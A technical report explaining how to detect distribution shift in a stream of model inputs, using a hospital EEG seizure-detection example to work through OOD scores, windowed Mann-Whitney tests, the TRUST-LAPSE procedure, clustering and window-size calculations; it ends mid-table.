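# Detecting distribution shift in a stream of model inputs with windowed tests on per-sample scores

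## The problem: noticing that the inputs have changed

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar inputs but, as Kent noted in *DOODLER* (2021), still answer with high confidence. A monitor is a second program that checks incoming inputs and warns when they stop resembling the training data. One common kind scores each input by how unfamiliar it is, compares a batch of recent scores with a batch from familiar inputs, and warns when the two batches differ too much.

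A hospital might use a program to detect epileptic seizures in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The program's developers trained it on adults. The hospital runs it on adults, then on children for five hours, then on adults again. Nobody tells the program about the change or gives it labels, which here are a specialist's verdicts on whether each stretch of EEG contains a seizure. This schedule is invented, but the two patient groups come from a real study. In *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022) trained a seizure classifier on 60-second clips from Stanford patients aged 20 to 60. Their shifted data included recordings of patients under 20 from Lucile Packard Children's Hospital.

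Labels arrive slowly because a specialist has to read the EEG recordings by eye. In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), the recordings from the Stanford hospitals lasted an average of 22.6 hours for adults and 43.8 hours for children. Technicians and trainees make quicker notes first, but when a board-certified clinician checked a sample of these notes, only 37% of the marked seizures were real, and the notes included 45% of the real seizures.

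The same researchers measured how a mismatch in age affects a seizure detector. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random clip with a seizure gets a higher output than a random clip without one; 0.5 is chance. With 60-second clips, the adult-trained detector lost 14 points (0.14) on children. With 12-second clips it lost only 4, while a detector trained on children lost 26 points on adults. These figures are rough because the test sets held only about 240 clips each.

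*Optimal training dataset composition for SVM-based, age-independent, automated epileptic seizure detection* (Bogaarts, Gommer and colleagues, 2016) found a smaller gap with an older type of classifier. On newborns, the adult-trained version scored 0.86 and the newborn-trained version 0.90, after a correction for each patient's baseline EEG. Without the correction, they scored 0.70 and 0.76. There was almost no gap when the newborn-trained version was tested on adults. A shift in age can therefore reduce performance a lot or hardly at all, and knowing that the shift has happened isn't enough to tell which. A 2026 review, *Advanced Multimodal Learning for Seizure Detection and Prediction*, still lists generalisation across patients among the field's most persistent difficulties, with age as one of the causes.

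### The terms, on one stream

Suppose a stream consists of 1,200 one-minute clips. Clips 1 to 600 are from adults, 601 to 900 from children, and 901 to 1,200 from adults. The adult clips are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the distribution the developers trained the model on. The children's clips come from a different distribution, so they are out-of-distribution (OOD). An unbroken stretch from one distribution is a regime, so this stream has three, with lengths L of 600, 300 and 300 samples. The change points are clips 601 and 901, where new regimes begin. If the monitor raises an alarm at clip 641, the detection delay is 40 samples, or 40 minutes. An alarm at clip 350 is a false alarm because the children's clips have not started yet.

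The literature uses "OOD" more loosely than this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a continuum of meanings, from statistical shifts in the raw input to entirely new content. An input can also be anomalous without being OOD. An adult who grinds their teeth during the recording produces a strange clip, but it may be a rare draw from the ID distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that outliers can fall in sparse regions of the training distribution without any shift.

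### From a clip to one number

Each clip in the Stanford data has 19 channels with 200 readings a second for 60 seconds, or 228,000 readings. Comparing two batches of clips directly would therefore mean comparing distributions in 228,000 dimensions. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) call the direct test unfeasible for high-dimensional data and first compute a score, a single number per input. Their scores tend to be lower for OOD inputs, but this report uses the opposite convention.

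The stream of clips then becomes a stream of numbers, and the search for a change point becomes a one-dimensional problem, as Bhaskhar and colleagues point out. Single numbers also have an order, unlike lists of 228,000 readings, so one can rank them or plot the fraction below each value without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

Three families of score are common:

- Softmax confidence uses the classifier's own output. The softmax function turns the raw outputs into class probabilities, and the score is the negative of the largest probability, so an unsure classifier produces a high score. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) also gives the energy score, $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which works on the raw outputs $f_k$ directly.
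- Feature-space distance takes the model's internal representation of the input, typically from its penultimate layer, and measures how far it lies from the representations of training data. The Mahalanobis distance, a frequent choice, adjusts for how widely the training data vary in each direction.
- Reconstruction error needs a second network, which learns to compress ID inputs and rebuild them. Kent scores an input by the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt copy.

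AUROC can evaluate both seizure detectors and OOD scores. For an OOD score, it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Bhaskhar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.36 for softmax confidence on EEGs from other institutions. This is worse than chance because the classifier tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar clips. Their own score, which combines distance and similarity in feature space, reached 0.77. That figure is for all the outside institutions together, so it may not hold for the children alone.

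A single method's AUROC also varies between datasets. Kent's reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.96 when the familiar data were handwritten digits and the OOD data were pictures of clothing, but only 0.60 when the familiar data were celebrity faces and the OOD data were photographs of everyday objects and animals.

Reducing each input to one number can hide a shift. If the inputs change but the distribution of scores does not, no analysis of the scores can reveal the change, however many scores there are.

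### Why one score is weak evidence

Bhaskhar and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.74 on audio clips of spoken words. This means that a randomly chosen OOD input scores lower than a randomly chosen ID input about one time in four. With that much overlap, a single threshold separates the two groups poorly.

Suppose ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.74 then means their averages are 0.91 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the averages wrongly flags 32% of ID inputs and misses 32% of OOD inputs. If the EEG score were this good, the monitor would flag about 290 of the 900 adult clips and miss nearly 100 of the 300 children's clips. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. For example, a threshold high enough to flag just 5% of adult clips would catch 23% of children's clips. The measured results were similar. The EEG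 score had an AUROC of 0.77, and the threshold that caught 80% of OOD clips also flagged about a third of the ID clips.

Neighbouring clips usually share a regime, so averaging their scores makes the regimes easier to tell apart. If 25 consecutive scores are independent, their average has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single score. The two groups then lie about 4.5 of these smaller standard deviations apart, and the halfway threshold errs about 1% of the time. Statisticians call an unusual run of scores a collective anomaly, which *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (2020) defines as a stretch of consecutive observations that need not be anomalous one by one but together form an anomalous pattern.

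That 1% rests on the assumptions that all 25 clips come from the same regime and that their scores are independent. The first holds for most of the example stream, where only 48 of the 1,176 possible windows of 25 clips straddle a change point. The second is much more doubtful. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes adjacent EEG windows as highly correlated, both because they overlap and because they usually reflect the same mental state. The continuity that makes it reasonable to pool neighbouring scores also means that 25 of them carry less information than 25 independent scores would.

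### Three tasks that share a name

"OOD detection" can refer to at least three jobs, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Single-input classification judges each input separately. A typical rule, used in *The Best of Both Worlds*, flags an input if its score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ and accepts it otherwise. The order in which inputs arrive doesn't matter, so shuffling the 1,200 clips would not change how any of them is classified. AUROC is one measure of performance on this task.

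Single-alarm detection is used to find one permanent change. In the standard model, the scores $Z_t$ follow a distribution $F_0$ before an unknown time $\kappa$ and another distribution $F_1$ from then on. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces the field to the industrial quality control of Shewhart and Page. The alarm should come as soon as possible after the change, but faster detection means more false alarms. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a simple procedure takes 60 samples to detect a change, and an attempt to be quicker sets off a false alarm at sample 112. A delay of 60 samples is two months for daily data and an hour for one-minute EEG clips.

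*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this model to the errors of a program that predicts how road users will move. It grades an alarm time $\tau$ by the worst-case average detection delay,

$$\mathrm{WADD}(\tau)=\sup_{t\ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[(\tau-t+1)^+\mid \epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_{t-1}\big],$$

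where $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_{t-1}$ are the errors before a change at time $t$. In words: take the average delay after a change, then assume the least favourable time for the change and the least favourable history before it. (The $+1$ counts the first changed sample, so the alarm at clip 641 would have a delay of 41 by this formula.) Delay means little without the rate of false alarms beside it, which is why *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) compares methods at matched mean times to a false alarm.

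The usual starting point is still a model with a single change. *STREAM-OOD* (Khalili, Bardey and Smyth, 2026) assumes that a stream of standardised scores changes once, at an unknown time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same model for monitoring language models, but adds that the data may keep shifting after the first change.

The hospital instead needs stream labelling, which gives a verdict on every clip in a stream that switches back and forth. The system must raise a flag when the children's recordings begin and clear it when the adults' recordings return. According to *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025), most online change-point methods look for a single change point, so they have no rule for detecting the return. The closest concept in statistics is the epidemic changepoint,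 which *anomaly* (2020) describes as one change away from the typical distribution and a later change back to it. In *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, Noonan (2021) studies a change that lasts for $l$ samples, where $l=\infty$ is the classical permanent change.

If the monitor reacts 40 clips late at both change points, it has a delay of 40 and no false alarms as a single-alarm detector. As a stream labeller, it gets 80 of 1,200 clips wrong, or 7%. If the same stream switched every 100 clips, the delay would still be 40, but there would be 11 change points and 440 wrong labels, or 37% of the stream. With regimes shorter than 40 clips, the flag would go up only after the children had left, so a delay that merely postpones a single alarm could make a stream labeller miss the whole regime.

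### Hypotheses for one input and for a window

Both the verdict on one input and the verdict on a batch fit the form of a statistical test, which starts from a null hypothesis $H_0$ and rejects it if the data would be too surprising under it. For a single input $x_t$,

$$H_0: x_t\sim P_{\mathrm{ID}}\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: x_t\not\sim P_{\mathrm{ID}}.$$

The test rejects $H_0$ when the score exceeds a critical value. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) explain in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* that the chance of flagging an ID input is the type-I error $\alpha$, often 0.05, and the chance of flagging an OOD input is the power. The 23% in the arithmetic above is the power of a single score at $\alpha=0.05$.

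For a window there are two batches of scores: a reference window from inputs known to be ID, with distribution $F_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a test window of $w$ consecutive scores from the stream, with distribution $F_{\mathrm{test}}$. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: F_{\mathrm{test}}=F_{\mathrm{ref}}\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: F_{\mathrm{test}}\neq F_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

Several statistics can be used to test whether the scores have shifted. Dadalto and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two windows' cumulative distributions. Bhaskhar and colleagues use the Mann-Whitney statistic, which depends only on how the scores from the two windows rank against each other. Kent tests a narrower, one-sided hypothesis, that the stream's average score is no higher than the ID average $\mu$, with $t=(\bar{s}-\mu)/(\sigma/\sqrt{w})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the window's average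 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of ID scores. Pooling $w$ scores multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt{w}$, so a shift of 0.91 standard deviations gives a $t$ of about 4.5 when $w=25$.

That gain is limited when the shift is small. Caron and colleagues prove that if the distance between the two distributions is too small relative to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of test samples, the power of their test does not rise above $\alpha$, and they note that no other test can have high power there either. The 5% error rate also applies only to one test on one window. A monitor that repeats the test after every clip can raise a false alarm each time, so the more useful figure is the average run length, the mean number of ID samples before the first false alarm.

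The window hypotheses also don't match the labels that the hospital wants, which are for individual clips. Both hypotheses treat the test window as a sample from one distribution, but just after clip 601, a window of 25 might hold 20 clips from adults and 5 from children. $H_0$ is then false and the test is right to reject it, but flagging the whole window mislabels the 20 adult clips.

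## The windowed rank test and the two-group split, step by step

A monitor for the hospital's stream has to give a verdict for each of 1,200 scores. One procedure combines a rank test from the 1940s, a pair of windows from database research and a score taken from inside the neural network.

The rank test comes from *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...* by Mann and Whitney (1947). Wilcoxon had proposed an equivalent test in 1945 but gave only a few points of the statistic's distribution. Mann and Whitney found a recurrence relation that produces the whole distribution, computed tables for samples of up to eight values each, and proved that the distribution approaches normal as the samples grow. The test goes by both names.

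The two windows come from *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004). Its algorithm fills a baseline window with the first data points after the last detected change, and another window with the most recent points. It slides the recent window forward one point at a time and reports a change when the distance between the windows exceeds a threshold. Then it empties both windows and starts again. The algorithm runs several pairs of windows of different sizes in parallel, because small windows can catch sudden large changes and large windows can catch smaller, lasting ones.

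On the hospital's stream, this algorithm would ideally report a change soon after clip 601, adopt the children's clips as its new baseline, and report another change soon after clip 901. From those two reports alone, the hospital could not tell which clips resemble the training data. TRUST-LAPSE, a monitoring framework by Bhaskhar and colleagues, builds on the algorithm, but its reference window always holds scores from training data. Every comparison therefore checks for resemblance to that data, and the flag can clear when the adults return.

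### The Mann-Whitney statistic

Suppose the reference window holds $m$ scores $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and the test window holds $n$ scores $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The statistic $U$ is the number of pairs, out of all $mn$, in which the test score is the higher one:

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,y_j>x_i\,].$$

A tie usually counts as half a pair. If both windows come from the same continuous distribution, each pair is equally likely to fall either way, so $U$ averages half of $mn$. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* entry gives this mean and the variance:

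$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\frac{mn}{2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[U]=\frac{mn(m+n+1)}{12}.$$

The variance is larger than $mn/4$, the variance for $mn$ independent fair coin tosses, because pairs that share a score tend to have the same outcome. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives $z$, which roughly follows the standard bell curve when nothing has shifted.

Suppose a reference window has the scores 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 2.3 and 3.1, and a test window has 1.8, 2.6, 2.9, 3.5 and 4.0. The test score 1.8 exceeds two of the reference scores, 2.6 and 2.9 exceed four each, and 3.5 and 4.0 exceed all five, so $U=2+4+4+5+5=20$ out of a possible 25. MathWorld's *Mann-Whitney U Test* gives a quicker method for longer windows, which is to rank all the scores together, add up the ranks of one window, and subtract the smallest sum that window could have. Here the test scores have ranks 3, 6,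 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 35, and $35-15=20$.

Without a shift, $U$ would average 12.5 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{22.9}\approx 4.79$, so $z=7.5/4.79\approx 1.57$. The windows are small enough to compute the exact p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when nothing has shifted. Ten ranked scores can split into two windows of five in 252 ways, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. In 19 of them $U$ is 20 or more, and in another 19 it is 5 or less, so the two-sided p-value is $38/252\approx 0.15$.

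So 80% of the pairs are ordered as expected under a shift, but the test does not reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. With five scores per window, rejection would require at least 23 of the 25 pairs to be ordered that way. Two windows of 25 scores each, with the same 80%, would give $z\approx 3.6$. Enlarging only the reference window also helps, and it adds no delay because ID scores are available in advance. With 1,000 reference scores and the same 80%, the five test scores would give $z\approx 2.3$ and a p-value of about 0.02.

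### Ranks compared with averages and cumulative distributions

An ordinary two-sample t-test, which compares averages, gives a p-value of about 0.09 on the same ten scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, gives 0.36. That gap is at a score of 2.3, where 80% of the reference scores are no higher, compared with 20% of the test scores.

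The one-sided t-test from Kent appears far more sensitive, but it treats the ID average and standard deviation as exactly known. This is reasonable when they come from a large ID test set, as Kent intends, but not when they come from five scores. With the reference window's average of 1.96 and standard deviation of 0.81, the test gives $t\approx 2.7$.

Using ranks matters most when a score is extreme. If a loose electrode turns the test score 4.0 into 40, $U$ is still 20, because 40 exceeds the same five reference scores as before. But Kent's $t$ jumps from 2.7 to over 22, so one bad clip would set off the alarm. In the two-sample t-test, the same clip inflates the estimated spread so much that $t$ falls from 1.9 to 1.1. Ranks also stay the same under any increasing transformation, so the rank test gives the same result whether the monitor uses a score or its logarithm.

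When the scores are normally distributed and the samples are large, Mann-Whitney needs only about 5% more data than the t-test to detect the same small shift. A bigger drawback is that ranks don't record how far apart the scores are. Once every test score exceeds every reference score, $U$ is at its maximum, which corresponds to $z\approx 8.6$ for two windows of 50. Inputs just outside the ID range and inputs far outside it then produce the same test value.

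The rank test can miss a change in spread alone. Suppose the reference scores are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, and the test scores are 0.5, 1.0, 3.0 and 3.5. The two high test scores exceed all four reference scores and the two low ones exceed none, so $U=8$ out of 16, exactly its average under the null hypothesis. Even with 50 scores per window in the same pattern, $U$ would still be at its average, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap would be 0.5, well above the 0.27 needed at the 5% level. Mann and Whitney proved that their test is consistent, meaning that its power approaches 1 as the samples grow, when one cumulative distribution lies above the other at every point, but in this example the two curves cross.

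Kifer and colleagues measured the effect on simulated streams of two million points, with a change every 20,000 points, for a total of 99 changes per stream. They ran window pairs of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points and counted how many of their algorithm's reports were on time. The table also includes their own statistic, $\phi$. They set the thresholds so that each pair of windows had at most a 5% chance of a false report within 50,000 points from an unchanging distribution.

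| Data | On time, Mann-Whitney (Wilcoxon) | On time, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | On time, $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, the range changes | 0 | 25 | 86 |
| Normal, mean and spread change | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Exponential, the rate changes | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Binomial, the parameters change | 25 | 20 | 11 |
| Poisson, the mean changes | 31 | 16 | 9 |

The uniform data stay centred on zero while their range widens or narrows, and the rank test misses every change. On the binomial and Poisson counts it reports the most changes on time, although Kifer and colleagues caution that they had no proven error bound for it on discrete data. Most of the changes outside the uniform row are small, and every test misses the majority of them.

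The statistic $\phi$ gives more weight to changes in the tails. For single numbers, with cumulative distributions $F_1$ and $F_2$ and their average $\bar F$, it is

$$\phi=\sup_x\frac{|F_1(x)-F_2(x)|}{\sqrt{\min\{\bar F(x),\,1-\bar F(x)\}}}.$$

The ratio is 0.15 when the proportion of points below some value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and 0.45 when it falls from 0.1 to zero, although the gap is 0.1 in both cases.

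Mann-Whitney is a reasonable choice for a stream of OOD scores because the scores are designed to rise on unfamiliar inputs. It fails when a new regime contains both unusually low and unusually high scores, as might happen in a ward with many flat recordings and many noisy ones. Since $U/mn$ estimates the AUROC, the test can't reliably detect a shift for which the score's AUROC is 0.5, however large the window.

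The test can also score a single input. *STOOD-X METHODOLOGY* (Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) uses a one-sided Mann-Whitney test to compare the distances from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the training data with the distances from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The p-value is the score, with low values for OOD inputs. On ImageNet, the AUROC for the kinds of OOD image more similar to the training data rose from 0.72 with 9 neighbours to 0.82 with 500. However, the 500 distances all start from the same input, so they are not independent, and the p-value is better used to rank inputs than as an error rate. The method classifies each input separately and pools nothing over time, so it does not test a stream for shift.

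### TRUST-LAPSE from input to verdict

TRUST-LAPSE first needs a score for each input. Its developers draw a random sample of the training data, which they call the coreset, and run it through the classifier. From a layer just before the output they take each input's internal representation, a list of numbers $h(x)$. For each class $c$, such as "seizure" and "no seizure", they compute the mean $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of these lists. The distance part of the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

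$$s_{\text{dist}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix adjusts for spread. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a clip 10 units from the mean has a squared distance of 100 when it deviates only in the first feature, but 1 when it deviates only in the second.

The other part, $s_{\text{sim}}$, comes from the cosine similarity between the new input and the coreset inputs $x_i$:

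$$\cos(x,x_i)=\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x_i)\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The score is the product $s(x)=s_{\text{dist}}(x)\cdot s_{\text{sim}}(x)$, which Bhaskhar and colleagues compare to a logical "and". If one part has a much narrower range than the other, they normalise both before multiplying. Distance is highest for unfamiliar inputs, but cosine similarity is highest for familiar ones. For the product to rise with unfamiliarity, anyone who reimplements the score has to reverse the similarity, for example by using one minus the cosine.

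The distance accounts for most of the product's performance on the audio clips. The distance alone reached an AUROC of 0.728, the similarity alone reached 0.658, and their product reached 0.739. On two image datasets, the product improved on the better of the two scores by half a point or less. A coreset of 2% of the audio training data gave an AUROC within 0.002 of the figure for all of it.

The rest of the procedure works on the scores alone:

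1. Draw $w_A$ inputs at random from the training data or the coreset. Their scores form the reference window.
2. Take $w_B$ consecutive scores from the stream as the test window. Bhaskhar and colleagues set both window sizes to 25 for images and 50 for audio and EEGs.
3. Compute the Mann-Whitney statistic between the two windows. The result is the test value for one sample, $x_t$.
4. Move the test window forward by one sample and repeat, keeping the same reference window, until every sample with a full window has a test value.
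5. Sort all the test values into two groups with 2-means clustering. Trust the predictions on the samples in one group and flag those in the other.

TRUST-LAPSE describes two decision rules. One is the usual rejection at a significance level of 0.05, and the other is clustering. The experiments on simulated streams used the clustering to assign verdicts, and once it has set its boundary, the 0.05 level has no further effect.

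### How 2-means draws the boundary

2-means clustering starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each value to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until no value changes group. This makes the total squared distance between values and their centres small, although the outcome can depend on the starting centres. In one dimension, the result is a cut-off halfway between the two group averages. If the test values are −0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 3.8, 4.4 and 5.1, the group averages are 0.2 and 4.43, so the cut-off is 2.32.

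The method is attractive because nobody has to choose the boundary. The boundary also adapts to an unrepresentative reference window. If the random draw contains low scores, all the test values rise, and the boundary rises with them.

The same adaptability causes false alarms when the stream hasn't shifted, because 2-means always returns two groups. If every input is ID and the $z$ values follow a bell curve, the boundary falls at their average and the monitor flags about half of the stream. Clustering p-values gives a similar result. Without a shift, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the boundary falls at 0.5.

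It also matters which number goes into the clustering. Bhaskhar and colleagues cluster "Mann-Whitney scores", a term that could cover $U$, $z$ or the p-value. Suppose half of the windows are shifted and have p-values near 0, while the other half are ID and have evenly spread p-values. If the boundary is $b$, the low group contains all the shifted windows and a fraction $b$ of the ID windows, and its average is $b^2/(2(1+b))$. The high group has an average of $(1+b)/2$. Setting $b$ halfway between these averages gives

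$$2b^2+2b-1=0,\qquad b=\frac{\sqrt3-1}{2}\approx 0.37.$$

The monitor would therefore flag 37% of the ID windows, even though the shifted windows are about as easy to recognise as possible. Clustering $z$ avoids this. With the EEG score's AUROC of 0.77 and windows of 50, shifted windows have an average $z$ of about 4.65. If the $z$ values of both kinds of window are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the boundary is near 2.3 and only 1% of the ID windows exceed it.

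The table extends this calculation to streams with fewer shifted windows, again leaving out windows that straddle a change point. The last two columns show the percentage of ID windows that the monitor would wrongly flag.

| Shifted windows in the stream | Wrongly flagged when clustering p-values | Wrongly flagged when clustering $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 49% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.4% |
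| 25% | 41% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 37% | 1.0% |

Even with $z$, the split works only when there are enough shifted windows. When they make up only 2% of the stream, cutting the large ID group in two reduces the squared distances more than separating the small shifted group does.

This is a serious problem for a monitor that has to run live. At clip 300 the hospital has recorded only adults, so the clustering would flag about half of them. Children start to arrive after clip 600, but it takes 12 of their clips to reach 2% of the stream and 67 to reach 10%. The monitor would take about an hour to find a sensible boundary, on top of any delay from the window itself. After 6,000 adult clips instead of 600, it would need about 670 children's clips to reach 10%. Each new run of the clustering can also change whether earlier clips are flagged. Clustering only the most recent test values shortens the wait,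 but during any long run of adult clips those values would again all come from a single group.

A program can guard against that case by checking how far apart the groups are. When 2-means cuts one bell curve in half, the group averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 4.65 in the EEG example. The program could flag nothing when the gap is below, say, 3. This makes the method safer, but it means someone has to choose a threshold after all.

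Anyone running the test must also decide which direction of shift to flag. Softmax confidence has an AUROC below 0.5 on the EEGs, so windows of unfamiliar clips get unusually low values of $U$. A program that clusters $U$ and flags the higher group would flag the familiar clips instead of the unfamiliar ones. Clustering the absolute value of $z$ catches shifts in both directions, but it would still flag between a third and a half of the windows on a stream that never switches.

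### Other ways to turn test values into verdicts

The simplest alternative is to use a preset threshold and flag a window when, for example, $|z| > 1.96$. This works from the first full window and, in theory, flags 5% of ID windows whether or not the stream ever switches.

That 5% is an average over many possible reference windows, and a monitor normally keeps only one. When the two windows are equally long, half of the variance of $U$ comes from the reference window, which stays the same along the stream. About one random reference window in twenty is so unrepresentative that at least 22% of ID windows exceed the threshold. A longer reference window reduces the problem. Bhaskhar and colleagues also suggest comparing the stream with several reference windows.

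Kifer and colleagues choose their threshold by simulation. They slide a window along a stream of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution, record the largest test value, and repeat this 500 times. The threshold is the level that only 5% of these maxima exceed. They proved that the maximum has the same distribution whenever the data come from a continuous distribution, so one set of simulations works for any such stream of independent points. EEG clips are not independent, so a hospital would do better to run the monitor on a long, held-out recording of adults in its original order and set the threshold from the resulting test values.

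With a single threshold, the flag can switch on and off repeatedly when test values stay close to that threshold. Suppose six successive values of $z$ are 2.1, 3.2, 2.6, 1.8, 2.4 and 0.7. With a threshold of 2.3, the flag goes up, down, up and down again. Engineers often avoid this by using one threshold to raise the flag and a lower one to clear it. If $z$ must exceed 3 to raise the flag and fall below 1 to clear it, the same six values raise it once and clear it once. The monitor then usually reacts later to both the start and the end of a shift, and it may miss a weak shift whose test values never reach the upper threshold.

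A two-state hidden Markov model replaces the thresholds with probabilities. It assumes that the stream is always in one of two unobserved states, ID or OOD, and that it moves from ID to OOD with probability $a$ per sample and back with probability $b$. Each state has its own distribution of scores, with densities $f_0$ for ID and $f_1$ for OOD. If $\pi_{t-1}$ is the probability of being in the OOD state after the previous score, the update for a new score $s_t$ is

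$$\pi_t^-=(1-b)\,\pi_{t-1}+a\,(1-\pi_{t-1}),\qquad \pi_t=\frac{\pi_t^-f_1(s_t)}{\pi_t^-f_1(s_t)+(1-\pi_t^-)f_0(s_t)}.$$

The left-hand equation accounts for a possible switch since the last sample, and the right-hand one accounts for the new score. The model can use single scores directly, so it needs no window. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.77 puts the mean ID and OOD scores 1.04 standard deviations apart. With that separation and ID regimes that last 400 clips on average, the probability of the OOD state takes about 11 OOD clips to rise from its low starting point to one half.

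This efficiency depends on knowing the density $f_1$, which the hospital may not know because it describes scores from a kind of shift that may never have occurred. A program can estimate $f_1$ from the stream, but only after enough shifted data have arrived, as with 2-means. The model also assumes that scores within a regime are independent of each other. Test values from overlapping windows would badly violate this assumption, because neighbouring windows of 50 share 49 scores and the model would count the same evidence many times. Bayesian change-point inference, a related approach that researchers have tried on traffic-camera streams, tracks how long the current regime has lasted.

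### Two points that the TRUST-LAPSE paper leaves open

The position of the test window differs between the formula and the prose. In the formula, the window for sample $x_t$ runs forward from $s(x_t)$ to $s(x_{t+w_B})$, which is strictly $w_B+1$ scores. Elsewhere, Bhaskhar and colleagues describe a window over the last few samples, which would run backward from $x_t$. A forward window of 50 one-minute clips delays each clip's result by about 50 minutes, while a backward window gives the result immediately.

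The two versions also make their mistakes in different places. On average, a window crosses a boundary halfway between the group averages when half of its clips have changed. In the example stream, that happens when clip 625 arrives, in both versions. The backward version flags clip 625 and misses the 24 children's clips before it. The forward version attaches the same result to clip 576, so it wrongly flags the last 25 adult clips before the change. When the adults return, the backward version wrongly flags about the first 25 adult clips, and the forward version misses about the last 25 children's clips. Attaching the result to the middle of the window would largely cancel these errors, but each clip would have to wait 25 minutes for its result.

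A separate difficulty is that the reference scores come from training data, and a model's representations of its training data can differ from those of new inputs from the same distribution. The Mahalanobis distance widens this gap if the reference window contains inputs that were used to estimate $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$. For a class with 500 such inputs and 50 normally distributed features, the average squared distance is 49.9 for the inputs used in the fit and 55.8 for new inputs from the same distribution. If each new input is paired with one used in the fit, the new input has the larger distance in about 65% of pairs, so two windows of 50 would give an average $z$ of around 2.5 with no shift.

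A preset threshold of 1.96 would flag most of the adult clips in that situation. The two-group split would be less affected, because the gap raises the test values of both adults and children. Kent avoids the problem by taking the ID average and standard deviation from a test set that the model did not train on. Using held-out adult clips as the reference window would avoid it for the rank test.

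## Mathematical evidence: window size and regime length

A longer test window averages out more of the noise in individual scores, but takes longer to fill with new data after a change point. The right length depends on how well a single score separates ID from OOD inputs and on how long the regimes last. A short calculation relates window length, separation and regime length, because the Mann-Whitney statistic estimates the score's AUROC.

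### From the AUROC to the test value

When every input in the test window is OOD, each of the $mn$ pairs behind $U$ consists of a random ID score and a random OOD score. The OOD score is the higher one with a probability equal to the AUROC, $A$. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U}{mn}\right]=A.$$

This identity holds for distributions of any shape. It also holds when neighbouring scores are correlated, although $U/(mn)$ then varies more from window to window.

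Without a shift, the average would be 0.5. For two windows of $w$ scores each, the variance $mn(m+n+1)/12$ gives $U/(mn)$ a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{6w}$. Dividing the distance from 0.5 by this standard deviation gives the expected test value of a fully shifted window:

$$\mathbb{E}[z]\approx(A-0.5)\sqrt{6w}.$$

On the audio clips, $A$ was 0.739. With windows of 50, the standard deviation is about 0.058, so a shifted window lies on average $0.239/0.058\approx4.1$ standard deviations above 0.5. Doubling this distance would take four times as many scores per window.

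### How many scores a window needs

A two-sided test at the 5% level flags a window when $|z|>1.96$. If the expected $z$ of a shifted window were exactly 1.96, noise would push about half of the shifted windows below the threshold. For 90% of them to exceed it, the expected $z$ has to be higher by 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its centre. Setting $(A-0.5)\sqrt{6w}$ equal to 3.24 and solving for $w$ gives Noether's sample-size formula for windows of equal length:

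$$w\approx\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2}{6(A-0.5)^2}=\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{6(A-0.5)^2}.$$

If the reference window is much longer than the test window, it adds almost no noise. The standard deviation of $U/(mn)$ falls to $1/\sqrt{12n}$, where $n$ is the length of the test window, and the required number of test scores halves.

| Score | AUROC | Scores per window, equal windows | Test scores, very long reference window |
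|---|---|---|---|
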